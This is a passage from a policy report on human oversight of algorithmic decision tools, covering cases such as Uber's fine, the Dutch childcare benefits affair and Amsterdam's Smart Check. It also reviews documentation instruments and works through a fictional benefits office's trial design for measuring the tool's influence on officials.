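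At the rationale stage, the authority found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automatic decisions. A driver who doesn't know what triggered a block cannot mention the closed road. At the implementation stage, being able to dispute a block afterwards did not make up for the lack of a human decision. The UK draft likewise requires human involvement before a decision takes effect.

Uber rejects the finding and calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports a weaker claim, that Uber "no longer" deactivated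 accounts permanently by automated means alone. The two versions are hard to reconcile, and Uber's appeal may settle which is right. As of October, no court had given a final ruling.

Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, the authority could still succeed on the temporary ones. A driver who cannot work for a week loses a week's income, and the ICO's draft similarly treats freezing a bank account over suspected fraud as a potentially significant decision. The small number of drivers is more relevant to the size of the fine. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, at about 1.85% of it, so the amount does not show how many people were affected or how badly.

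In an earlier dispute, drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud sued in Amsterdam, and Uber replied that a specialist team had reviewed their cases. A district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that the team's role was little more than symbolic. The courts' disagreement shows how much depends on the evidence a company can produce of what its reviewers did. In a draft that PPC Land describes, the Dutch authority likewise wants reviewers to have real power to overrule an algorithm and to use it when they should.

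The law behind the fine may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. An organisation that met these conditions could automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and often ordered them to repay tens of thousands of euros each. Officials took part in these decisions, which ruined thousands of families. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

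From 2013, the tax authority used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. This made foreign parents more likely to be investigated than Dutch parents with otherwise similar applications. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

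An official manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but the system gave no reasons for the scores, so the official had to find out what was supposed to be wrong. The tax authority often would not tell parents what they had done wrong or which documents were missing. The rationale stage therefore failed for both the reviewer and the parent, because neither could check whether the suspicion had any basis.

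Pressure on the authority to find fraud made the problem worse. Politicians were demanding action after a highly publicised fraud by a criminal gang, and the anti-fraud effort had to recover enough money to cover its own costs. The authority also applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs, or to prove the payment, could lose the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

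The model explains only part of the affair, though people often cite it as a disaster caused by an algorithm. Many parents came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency and treated its customers as a group. The all-or-nothing rule was as harsh on these parents as on those the model selected. Removing nationality from the model, which influenced whom the authority investigated, would have made the selection fairer. But under the rule, a parent who was €200 short would still have faced a debt of thousands of euros. An assessment confined to the model would have found the problem with nationality but missed the harshness of the rule.

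### The Home Office and Amsterdam

The evidence on IPIC, the British tool that recommends immigration cases for action, comes from internal documents and the Home Office's own account rather than an official finding. The tool's design helps determine which people officials consider for enforcement and in what order. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the tool's data included ethnicity, health markers and criminal convictions. Officials can reject its recommendations, so it looks like ordinary decision support.

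Its weak point is the rationale stage where, according to Privacy International, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Even if the Home Office is right that its staff consider every recommendation, it may therefore lack the records to prove it. The ICO's draft would require a record of the official's involvement in both kinds of decision. Requiring a short reason for each would make accepting a recommendation as much work as rejecting one, though officials in a hurry might paste in the same sentence every time.

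How staff use IPIC in practice is harder to judge. Outsiders would need override rates, time per case and a sample of accepted recommendations to tell whether the rule has changed any decisions.

Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems. Its tool, Smart Check, was meant to select welfare applications for investigation more fairly and accurately than caseworkers did. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, left out nationality and other sensitive characteristics, and consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

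The first version still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, and the city reweighted the training data to correct this. It then ran a three-month pilot on real applications in 2023. The bias was now reversed, with Dutch nationals and women more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

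Amsterdam took far more care at the design stage than was taken in the Dutch childcare case, but a correction that worked on old files did not hold for new applicants. At the rationale stage, the city had stated what the tool was supposed to achieve in terms that a pilot could refute, which made it possible to stop the project. At the implementation stage, it compared the tool with its own caseworkers before relying on it. The result shows that removing sensitive data and making a model easy to inspect do not guarantee that it will flag people fairly. Some critics take the result as proof that fair welfare models are impossible, but one model and one pilot are too little evidence for that.

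### How common such failures are

These cases cannot show how often decision support goes wrong. Regulators investigate after complaints, journalists look for harm, and the Home Office documents became public because a campaign group obtained them. Suppose 1,000 offices use similar tools, and investigators examine 20 of the offices after complaints and find that 15 failed. The failure rate is 75% among the offices examined, but among all 1,000 it could be anywhere from 1.5%, if none of the others failed, to 99.5%, if they all did.

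A lack of fines is equally poor evidence of compliance. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority imposed fines in only 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023. Close to 40% of the value of fines announced under the GDPR has been annulled or is under challenge. Some organisations don't know that they may be breaking the rules. According to Arnold & Porter, the ICO's research on recruitment found several employers that were probably making solely automated decisions without realising or acknowledging it.

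To estimate how common the problem is, a regulator would have to inspect a random sample of organisations and apply the same criteria to each. Until one does, the cases are best used to find out how failures happen. They are better than experiments for this purpose because they involve budgets, political pressure and rules that no laboratory would reproduce.

### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

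Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and introduce their own biases when they use their discretion. Requiring oversight that doesn't work, he argues, makes a questionable system look safe, so a government can adopt a tool it could not otherwise have defended. When something goes wrong, the official using the tool is blamed instead of the people who chose it.

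The first argument has a lot of support. Explanations and warnings often fail to help people spot errors, and most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The second argument is harder to test, because nobody can observe which tools governments would have rejected if they could not have promised a human reviewer. The benefits office makes it plausible, because even if an official has only six minutes to decide each case, a director can answer almost any criticism of the tool by saying that "an official decides every case".

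Defenders of oversight rules can answer that people do sometimes correct systems, depending on the conditions. Allegheny's workers caught many understated scores because they had other information and time to look at it. Criteria like the ICO's are meant to make such conditions compulsory and allow an outsider to enforce them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal could examine what Uber's review team actually did because the law required more than the team's existence. Without such a rule, Uber would not have needed reviewers, and a driver would have had less to challenge. A person can also hear facts missing from the data, such as why the cleaner's wages arrived late.

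This answers the claim that oversight rules are worthless, but leaves much of Green's objection unanswered. A regulator can check from documents whether staff have the authority, training and time to oversee a tool. Checking whether they can correct a wrong recommendation means measuring their performance, which none of the five UK criteria requires an organisation to do. Green proposes that, before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all, show evidence that its staff can oversee it in the way the agency proposes, and submit both to public review. This is compatible with the ICO's criteria but more demanding. The benefits office could produce the evidence on oversight by giving its officials a set of old claims with known outcomes, including some that the tool had wrongly flagged, and counting how many of those errors they correct with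 six minutes per claim.

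## Forms and records for documenting influence

If the cleaner challenges the delay, a reviewer has to rely on what the office wrote down at the time. The file will contain the score, the outcome and a signature. It probably won't show what was on the official's screen, how many minutes they had to decide, or what they thought of the claim before they saw the red 74.

Researchers, governments and campaign groups have designed forms to fill these gaps. Most cover a whole system, and staff complete them once and update them occasionally. A few cover individual decisions. Nearly all the forms record how people should use a system, but not how much it changes their decisions.

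### The reviewability framework

Cobbe and colleagues give the broadest list of records. They borrowed their approach from English administrative law, where courts mostly examine how a public body reached a decision, not whether the decision was right. They call a process reviewable if the organisation keeps enough records of both the people and the technology for someone else to examine a single case or the whole process. They divide the process into four stages.

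Commissioning covers everything that brings the system into existence. Managers should keep the documents that set out the system's purpose, why the organisation needs it and what it will replace, along with impact assessments, tenders, contracts and minutes of meetings about it. The contract can require the supplier to explain its product, which it may otherwise refuse to do. In an Australian case that Cobbe and colleagues cite, an applicant could not find out how a system had calculated rent subsidies because the system was a supplier's intellectual property.

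Developers building a model should record where the data came from, how they filled in missing values, which stand-ins they used for things they could not measure, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested the model. In the benefits office, a reviewer would learn from these records whether the tool predicts fraud specifically or any wrong payment.

The decision-making stage covers daily use. The organisation should keep the inputs and outputs for each case, what the user saw and in what form, the training and operating procedures, anything people did by hand, and the consequences of the decision. Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of what actually happens because practice tends to differ from the written procedure. For example, a manual may allow twenty minutes per claim when officials get only six.

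Records of investigations should cover audits and disclosures. For each audit, the organisation should record why it took place, what the auditors found and what changed afterwards. For each disclosure, it should record who received information about the system and on what basis.

An office that kept all these records could reconstruct what the official saw on screen and calculate its override rate for any month. It still could not calculate the tool's influence, because none of the records shows what the official would have decided without the score. The framework allows the office to create such a record, for instance by running the tool in shadow mode before launch, but does not prompt it to do so.

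### Forms that governments publish

Britain's central government departments must use a form called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to publish a record of every algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that deals with the public directly. The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), helps staff judge whether a tool could affect people's money, rights or eligibility, but gives no method for judging how much the tool influences the decision. A department therefore has to decide whether the influence is significant before it has any evidence.

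*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), which the government last updated in May 2025, has a short summary for the general public and a longer part for readers such as journalists and researchers. The longer part has fields for the tool's scope, its expected benefits, the previous process and the alternatives the organisation considered. Other fields cover how the tool fits into the decision, what it shows staff, how people review its output, how often they use it, what training they need and how someone can appeal. The guidance suggests around 150 words in total for the fields on the decision process.

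The guidance shows how to fill in the form using a fictional council that allocates about 3,000 secondary school places a year with a tool. The admissions team "sense checks" the allocation, schools can comment, officers can override the tool, and a director approves the result. This description does not show how many places the officers changed or how long they spent checking. The council counts overrides, but mentions this under the model's performance and gives no figure.

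The expected savings are more informative. The tool should save five employees four weeks' work each, which at 37 hours a week is 740 hours, or about 15 minutes per child. If staff used to spend that time applying the admissions rules themselves, the next question is how many minutes remain for the sense check. The field on the previous process would suit a baseline, such as the old error rate, but the council uses it to describe its spreadsheets and its dependence on one experienced employee.

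DWP's public record of its advances model contains better evidence. Its details about the hidden risk rating and the control group are directly relevant to influence, but it does not show how employees would decide the same requests without the model.

Canadian federal staff who want to automate decisions must first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that had about 80 questions when *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) described it. The answers produce one score for the risks of automation and another for how well the department manages them. The assessment has legal consequences. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, at the two highest impact levels, people must take part at specific points and a person must make the final decision. Departments must publish the assessment before launch.

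Requiring a person to make the final decision ensures only that someone signs it, and the cleaner's file already has a signature. The assessment also relies on what the department expects before anyone has used the system, so it can't show what the reviewers it lists do with the output.

The other instrument is a public register of AI systems, which the Canadian government released in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. The fields it lists include each system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and results, but not who reviews its output or how often they reject it. One entry describes a tool that highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire foreign workers. Whoever chose which details are essential has influenced what the officers notice, so an assessor would want to know what the tool leaves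 out.

### Mapping responsibility and oversight

Other forms start with the people around a system. Adensamer and colleagues built VerA, a free online tool, to find responsibility vacuums, where nobody answers for a decision. The user first lists everyone involved. They then answer questions about who carries out each task, who is responsible when something goes wrong, who has the authority to change or stop the system, and which channels exist for complaints, with "nobody" always a possible answer.

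VerA compares the answers and produces six kinds of warning:

- tasks that nobody carries out
- evaluators who also have other tasks, which threatens their independence
- people who are responsible for an area but do not have the task
- problems for which nobody is responsible
- people who are responsible for an area but have no authority to change it
- missing channels for communication and complaints.

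Suppose the benefits office lists its supplier as both developer and evaluator, and records that officials are responsible for incorrect use but only managers can change how the office uses the tool. Before anyone had handled a claim, VerA would raise doubts about the supplier's independence and show that the officials lack the authority to match their responsibility.

VerA only checks the answers against one another, so it gives no warning if the office enters a team leader who has the formal power to stop the tool but would never dare to use it. Adensamer and colleagues planned to test VerA in case studies, but the pandemic prevented this, so they discussed it with academics and with representatives of employers and workers instead. VerA is a plausible checklist, but there is no evidence that it prevents vacuums.

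In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out a more detailed template. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the risks of an AI system, and judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. The organisation first describes the task's goal, the AI system, the people who use it and their working conditions. It then separately describes the oversight at up to three levels: people who correct individual outputs, people who look for patterns across many cases, and people who enforce legal or contractual rules. At each level, it records how the overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene.

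This separation is useful because one person can have both roles. The official who handles the cleaner's claim uses the tool and is also supposed to catch its errors, but sees only one claim at a time. Only someone who looks across hundreds of claims would notice that late payslips were repeatedly causing false flags. If nobody in the office does this, the entry for that role in the template will be obviously blank.

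Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two people shared the oversight and that each might leave it to the other, a design flaw that takes little effort to find on paper. They did not test whether overseers caught more errors after someone had completed the template.

Britain's Cabinet Office takes a different approach in Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025). It grew out of the introduction of Assist, a generative AI tool for government communications staff. The toolkit uses questions to help teams imagine how well-meaning people might misuse a tool, in six categories:

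- quality assurance, such as staff who have no time to check the output
- a mismatch between the tool and the task
- perceptions, emotions and signals, such as fear for one's job
- workflow and organisational problems, including lost skills
- ethics, including discrimination
- loss of human contact and overreliance on technology.

The Assist team listed over 100 possible risks and reduced them to 33 priorities. It gave each member one category of risk to watch and met every two weeks to review the risks. The team gives login rates and survey questions about use and attitudes as examples of monitoring data, but neither shows whether Assist changed anyone's decisions.

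The toolkit does recommend regularly comparing AI-assisted decisions with human-only decisions, which is its only advice that comes close to measuring influence. The recommendation is a single line among the remedies for ethical risks, and the toolkit does not suggest a method, such as hiding the AI's output on a random share of claims.

Campaign groups have also produced forms. AlgorithmWatch's *Using AI responsibly* describes a tool that begins with a checklist to decide how thorough an assessment the system needs. The organisation then states its goals, how it will measure them, who is responsible for measuring them, and the results.

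| Instrument | Who completes it | When | Stages covered | Measured influence or description? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewability framework | Managers, developers and users | Throughout the system's life | All three | Description, plus case records that yield override rates |
| UK transparency standard | A lead in the public body | For publication at pilot or launch | All three | Description |
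| Canada's impact assessment | The federal department | Before launch | Mainly design and rationale | Description, converted into scores |
| VerA | The organisation introducing the system | Ideally before introduction | Mainly implementation | Description |
| Hidden-risks toolkit | A team with mixed skills | Before and during use | Mainly implementation | Description, with a suggested comparison |
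| 2026 oversight template | Developers, users or auditors of the system | At design reviews and audits | Design and implementation | Description, including intended outcomes |
| AlgorithmWatch tool | The organisation using the system | Goals first, results later | Mainly rationale and implementation | Results, but for goals the organisation chooses |

None of these instruments makes measured influence compulsory. An organisation could complete the last one honestly by reporting how much money it had saved.

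### Whether the records are complete, accurate and useful

Many records are missing altogether. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews research on public registers, including a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen that found more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5% of the Dutch entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. Canada's register covers 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies, though some of the others may not use AI. The British register listed more than 100 systems by November 2025, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), but there is no count of the systems that should be on it, so nobody can say whether most of them are listed.

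The gaps may follow a pattern. Peljto and colleagues cite Cath and Jansen's finding that the early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki mostly covered uncontroversial municipal uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

Existing entries tend to say little about the people who use the systems. In Canada's register, Das and colleagues found that departments rarely explained how they train staff to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Some entries for tools that classify or summarise documents mentioned no limitations. Das and colleagues read only the entries, so departments may train staff without recording it, but an outsider can't tell whether they do.

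Accuracy is harder to check. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Sixteen said their organisation had found problems in its records, such as missing details, irrelevant information or inconsistencies. The true share is probably higher, since an organisation has to look for such problems to find them. Twenty-three said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit, which shows how a complete set of records can be false. The participants came from an online survey platform and mostly had five years' experience or less, so the percentages are rough.

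Statements about oversight deserve particular suspicion, because people can check an AI system's output and still make mistakes. The ICO cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its output and 2% reported no oversight. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, radiologists missed cancers even though they were checking the AI's output.

Guidance on the subject can itself be wrong. The Cabinet Office toolkit states that 90% of judges' overrides in bail studies introduced more bias. This appears to misreport Angelova and colleagues' finding that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They counted judges rather than overrides, and measured misconduct after release rather than bias. A team that copied the toolkit's figure into its risk register would repeat the error.

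Dutch regulators and campaign groups told Nieuwenhuizen that the registers were of limited help to them. In Chappidi and colleagues' survey, only 11 of the 100 participants said that anyone outside their organisation had queried its records. Britain's Government Digital Service studied in March 2026 how well the published records increase public understanding and trust, according to its *Working in the open*. But a record could increase trust in a tool whose users never correct it.

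### When documentation becomes a formality

Critics conclude from such evidence that registers and assessments can be worse than useless. Cath and Jansen call the result "ethics theater", and Das and colleagues warn of a "performative compliance exercise". Ben Green's objection to human oversight rules also applies to forms, since a completed form can make a questionable system look safe.

Although outsiders got little from the Dutch registers, Nieuwenhuizen found that registering a system made civil servants consider whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. She called it a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Reviewing the wider research, Peljto and colleagues also find that registers work better as a tool for internal management than as a way for the public to hold anyone to account.

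If a form is useful because it makes people think, they have to complete it while they can still change their minds. The British guidance recommends starting during design, but the duty to publish begins only with a pilot or launch, when the organisation may already have signed a contract. Most teams need three to five hours to write the record once they have the information. The record can only summarise existing evidence, so the team has to run any comparison before writing it up.

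A form can still reveal that an organisation has no evidence of a tool's influence. Peljto and colleagues cite a survey of 34 European registers that recommends making organisations justify missing information instead of leaving fields empty. A form could apply this to influence with a single field: "How do you know what staff would decide without the tool?" Many offices would have to answer "We don't". That answer would be more informative than 150 words on the importance of human review, and it might make a director uncomfortable enough to pay for a trial.

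### Records of each decision

A form about the whole system cannot show why one official investigated one cleaner, so the office needs a record of the decision itself. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes a standard for records of decisions that call for judgement. A reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see how far they can rely on it, work through it again or see why they can't, and challenge it. The record must also be true, and the person who decides should write it at the time, because a reader cannot tell whether a later account is an excuse.

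Existing records often fall short of this. EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content or account, and to send a copy to a public database. Brandes used a language model to code 25 of these statements, each from a different platform, and checked its work. In 18 of them, the platform had filled in the form without any free text explaining why the content fell under the rule being applied. The sample is small, but these records were made under a detailed legal duty, and most organisations that use decision support have no comparable form.

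Software can help only with the simplest faults. Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records, with one defect in each copy. A standard format check rejected every copy that lacked a required field and none of the others. It also accepted a record in which the rule, the limits of the decision and the route for a challenge were all blank. Brandes built stricter checks, but a false record passes those too. An official could write "Full file reviewed, earnings gap unexplained" without reaching page six, and no check on the record alone would detect this.

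Checking whether a record is true requires evidence from outside it. The office's document system may log which pages the official opened and for how long, and a colleague could review a sample of files from scratch. A page log is easy to keep, but it monitors the official as well as the decision, and people who know about it may click through every page without reading. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, some employees reportedly became less active or lost focus when record-keeping began, while others became more careful.

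Collecting more records to make up for doubtful ones can create new problems. Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything, because detailed files about vulnerable people create a privacy risk and because reviewers may then have too much material to use. Someone investigating the cleaner's complaint, for example, does not need the server's memory use on the day of the decision. An organisation can also deliberately hide a problem by disclosing it among thousands of pages.

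A log of every decision should therefore be short. To study influence, an office mainly needs to record the recommendation and the version of the tool that produced it, whether the official saw it, any view the official recorded beforehand, the final decision, and when the official opened and closed the claim. Software can fill in nearly all of this. The easiest item to forget is whether the official saw the recommendation, because in most offices the official always does. Once an office hides the recommendation on a random share of claims, it needs this field to compare decisions made with and without the tool.

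Written reasons take the most time to record. An official who has six minutes per claim and spends two of them writing loses a third of the time for reading the file. Requiring reasons for a random one in ten claims, whether or not the official agrees with the tool, would cut the average writing time to 12 seconds per claim and still give reviewers 400 explanations from 4,000 claims. The office would have to choose when to ask. Officials who know at the start that they must explain a claim will probably read it more carefully than the rest, so their reasons would make the office's normal practice look better than it is. If the office asks only after they decide, the decision will be typical, but they may make up the explanation afterwards.

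## A worked assessment of one system

The fictional benefits office has bought its tool but not yet switched it on. The office receives 4,000 claims a month, and 40 officials decide them. It wants to know how much the tool will change the officials' decisions and whether they will catch its mistakes. The figures are invented, but the calculations would work the same way for a real office.

### Step 1: map the decision before the tool arrives

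An assessor sits with the officials for a week, because the manual may describe a process that nobody follows. At present an official opens every claim, reads the file for about twenty minutes, and either pays the claim or sends it for investigation, which delays payment by three weeks. Officials send 32% of claims for investigation and write a reason only for those. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists what reviewers need for independent judgement: expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organisation. The assessor can turn each into a factual question, such as what happened to the last official who paid a claim that proved fraudulent.

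The map also covers the changes the office plans to make. The screen will say "high risk", but the supplier explains that the tool predicts any wrong payment, including honest mistakes. The business case assumes that officials will need only six minutes per claim once they have the score, and that the office will later pay unflagged claims without opening them. Most of the promised saving therefore comes from officials spending less time reading claims. For now, officials still open every claim and have twenty minutes for each, because the office could not otherwise separate the effect of the tool from the effect of having less time.

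The assessor should also record how a false flag affects the claimant. DWP reports that when its model refers a request for an advance and an employee then approves it, the money arrives a median of one day later than after automatic approval. In the fictional office the delay is three weeks, so the tool would have to find more fraud to justify each false flag.

The office may not hold the data needed to compare groups of claimants. DWP could test its model for only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the claimants it referred had answered the equality questions.

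### Step 2: run the tool in shadow mode

For one month the tool scores every claim, but officials don't see the scores. It flags 1,200 of the 4,000 claims. Officials investigate 720 of the flagged claims (60%) and 560 of the other 2,800 (20%), so they already agree with the tool on 74% of claims. The office should compare any agreement rate it reports after launch with that figure.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an NHS chest X-ray service began in the same way, which allowed the hospital trust to approve the work as a service evaluation.

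Shadow mode can also expose faults before they harm anyone. The assessor reads a random sample of 100 of the 480 flagged claims that officials paid, and finds that in 22 of them, as in the cleaner's case, the claim was correct and the employer had paid wages late. The supplier promises to correct the earnings comparison in the next version.

Shadow mode cannot show how officials will react to the score. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes this point about silent testing in hospitals. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found relatively little discussion of how people interact with the systems, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) notes that no formal guidance for such trials exists yet.

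### Step 3: randomise which claims show the recommendation

The software now shows the tool's output on a random half of claims and hides it on the rest. It randomises flagged and unflagged claims separately, so that each type is split evenly between the two arms of the trial.

The office has to decide in advance how many claims it needs. Its main worry is false reassurance, in which officials investigate fewer unflagged claims because the tool raised no alarm, and it decides that a fall from 20% to 15% would matter. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large (the trial's power), and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. The standard formula is:

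claims per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.15, this gives:

7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 902

The office needs about 900 unflagged claims per arm. Since 70% of claims are unflagged, it needs about 1,300 claims in total per arm, which arrive in roughly three weeks. Detecting a fall half as large, from 20% to 17.5%, would take about 3,800 unflagged claims per arm. The office needs far fewer flagged claims because it expects a bigger change among them. About 80 per arm would be enough to detect a rise from 60% to 80%.

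To reduce spillover, the office could randomise officials instead, but it would need many more claims. Suppose each official decides 50 unflagged claims, and the intra-official correlation (the ρ in the design effect) is 0.05. With an average investigation rate of 20%, that corresponds to roughly two-thirds of officials having usual rates between 11% and 29%. The design effect and the new sample size are:

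1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

902 × 3.45 ≈ 3,100 unflagged claims per arm

That is about 63 officials per arm, but the office has only 40 in total. Collecting more claims from each official could not bring the requirement below 46 per arm, because at this correlation one official's claims can never provide more information than 20 independent ones (1 / 0.05). The office therefore randomises claims and accepts that spillover may hide some of the tool's influence.

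The trial produces these results:

| | Investigated, output hidden | Investigated, output shown | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 234 of 390 (60.0%) | 312 of 390 (80.0%) | +20.0 (13.7 to 26.3) |
| Not flagged | 182 of 910 (20.0%) | 127 of 910 (14.0%) | −6.0 (−9.5 to −2.6) |
| All | 416 of 1,300 (32.0%) | 439 of 1,300 (33.8%) | +1.8 (−1.8 to +5.4) |

Taken at face value, the output changed at least 10% of decisions, although the total hardly moved.

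The trial is much too small to show whether the changes were improvements. If officials found fraud in 4.0% of claims without the output and 4.4% with it, detecting the difference would take about 39,400 claims per arm, or nearly 20 months of the office's entire intake.

### Step 4: plant wrong recommendations

The office can learn more cheaply how officials respond when the tool is wrong. It selects 100 closed claims for which a full audit established the right answer, disguises the claimants, and attaches a wrong recommendation to each. Fifty are honest claims with a false flag, some of them involving late payslips, and fifty are fraudulent claims with a low score. The office mixes in 100 claims with right recommendations, because otherwise an official could get a perfect result by rejecting every recommendation. Officials decide the claims in a copy of the case system that cannot make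 payments, so the test affects no claimant.

Officials caught 62 of the 100 errors. A simple 95% interval is 0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 52% to 72%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 52% to 71%. Both methods treat the answers as independent, but each official gave several, so the true uncertainty is slightly greater.

The tool's wrong advice explains only some of the other 38. Different officials who decide the same 100 claims with no recommendation get 78 right, so the wrong advice lowers accuracy by about 16 percentage points (3 to 29). Officials with the advice catch 38 of the 50 false flags but only 24 of the 50 frauds that the tool scored low. When the office gives another set of officials the wrong advice and applies the business case's limit of six minutes per claim, they catch only 45 of the 100 errors.

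Airports provide a precedent. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, and records whether the security screener notices it. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for people monitoring radar and industrial inspectors. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) forbids any warning that a false image is coming and requires a message afterwards. It also requires airports' systems to be able to store individual results for at least 12 months.

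The best evidence that such tests measure something real comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). The study analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more projected images also did better in the covert tests. But their detection rate was higher for projected images than for real items, which they detected 79% of the time. The benefits office should therefore trust its test more for comparing twenty minutes with six than for predicting what share of errors officials will catch in daily work. Its officials also know they are taking a test, and may try harder than usual.

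Test cases have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report visible artefacts in 24% of projected images. A made-up benefit file with no crooked scans or missing pages might be just as easy to spot.

The planted errors also have to be of different kinds. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a rare T or O among similar letters, and planted extra targets. When every planted target was the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. If the office planted only late payslips, officials might learn to check pay dates but still miss forged tenancy agreements. The experiment also suggests that planting errors in daily work would make officials more alert to them. That would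 be good for claimants, but the results would overstate how well officials caught errors before the planting began.

Results are useful only if someone analyses them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit of the American agency that screens passengers, found that airports had submitted incomplete results for six years and that the agency had not analysed them nationally. When the agency did so, it concluded that the test images kept screeners vigilant but were a poor guide to training, because the system chose them at random. The benefits office can avoid this problem with training by recording the type of each planted error.

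### Step 5: audit the written reasons

During the trial, the office asks officials for a short reason just after they decide a claim, on a random tenth of claims (130 in each arm). A colleague blacks out any mention of the score, and two readers then go through the reasons without knowing which arm each came from. They look for a fact from the file that bears on the decision, other than the earnings figures the tool compares. "February's wages arrived on 3 March, see payslip" would count, but "Earnings gap" and "Full file reviewed" would not. The readers then open the file to check that the fact is there.

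Of the 130 reasons written with the output hidden, 91 (70%) contain such a fact, compared with 65 of 130 (50%) when it is shown. Without the first figure, the 50% might only reflect how officials write. The most likely explanation for the drop is that officials search the file less once they have seen a score, but they may search just as hard and write less because they think the score is explanation enough. The first explanation would be much stronger if the times at which they open and close claims showed that they also spend less time reading.

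The readers should report acceptances and overrides separately, for both flagged and unflagged claims. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes employers whose managers considered the successful candidates' answers but rejected low-scoring candidates with a click. An average across all candidates would have hidden this difference.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises an older ICO proposal that monitoring reports should identify reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they assessed its output. The audit only partly helps to establish whether reviewers assessed the output. An official can decide by the score and then look for a fact to support it, so the audit is better at detecting that an assessment was missing than at proving that one took place.

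### Step 6: set triggers for repeating the work

The results apply to one version of the tool, used in one way. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) notes that it remains unclear how often organisations should re-evaluate oversight. The office therefore ties repeats to events, with a yearly repeat of Step 4 in case none occurs:

| Trigger | Work to repeat |
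|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Steps 2 to 5 |
| New threshold | Steps 2 and 3, for claims whose flag changes |
| New screen or explanation | Steps 3 to 5 |
| Shorter time per claim or a higher workload target | Steps 3 to 5 |
| New rule on overrides or reasons | Steps 3 and 5 |
| A third of officials replaced | Step 4 |

For example, moving the threshold from 70 to 80 removes the flag only from claims that score 70 to 79, so the new trial can leave out all other claims.

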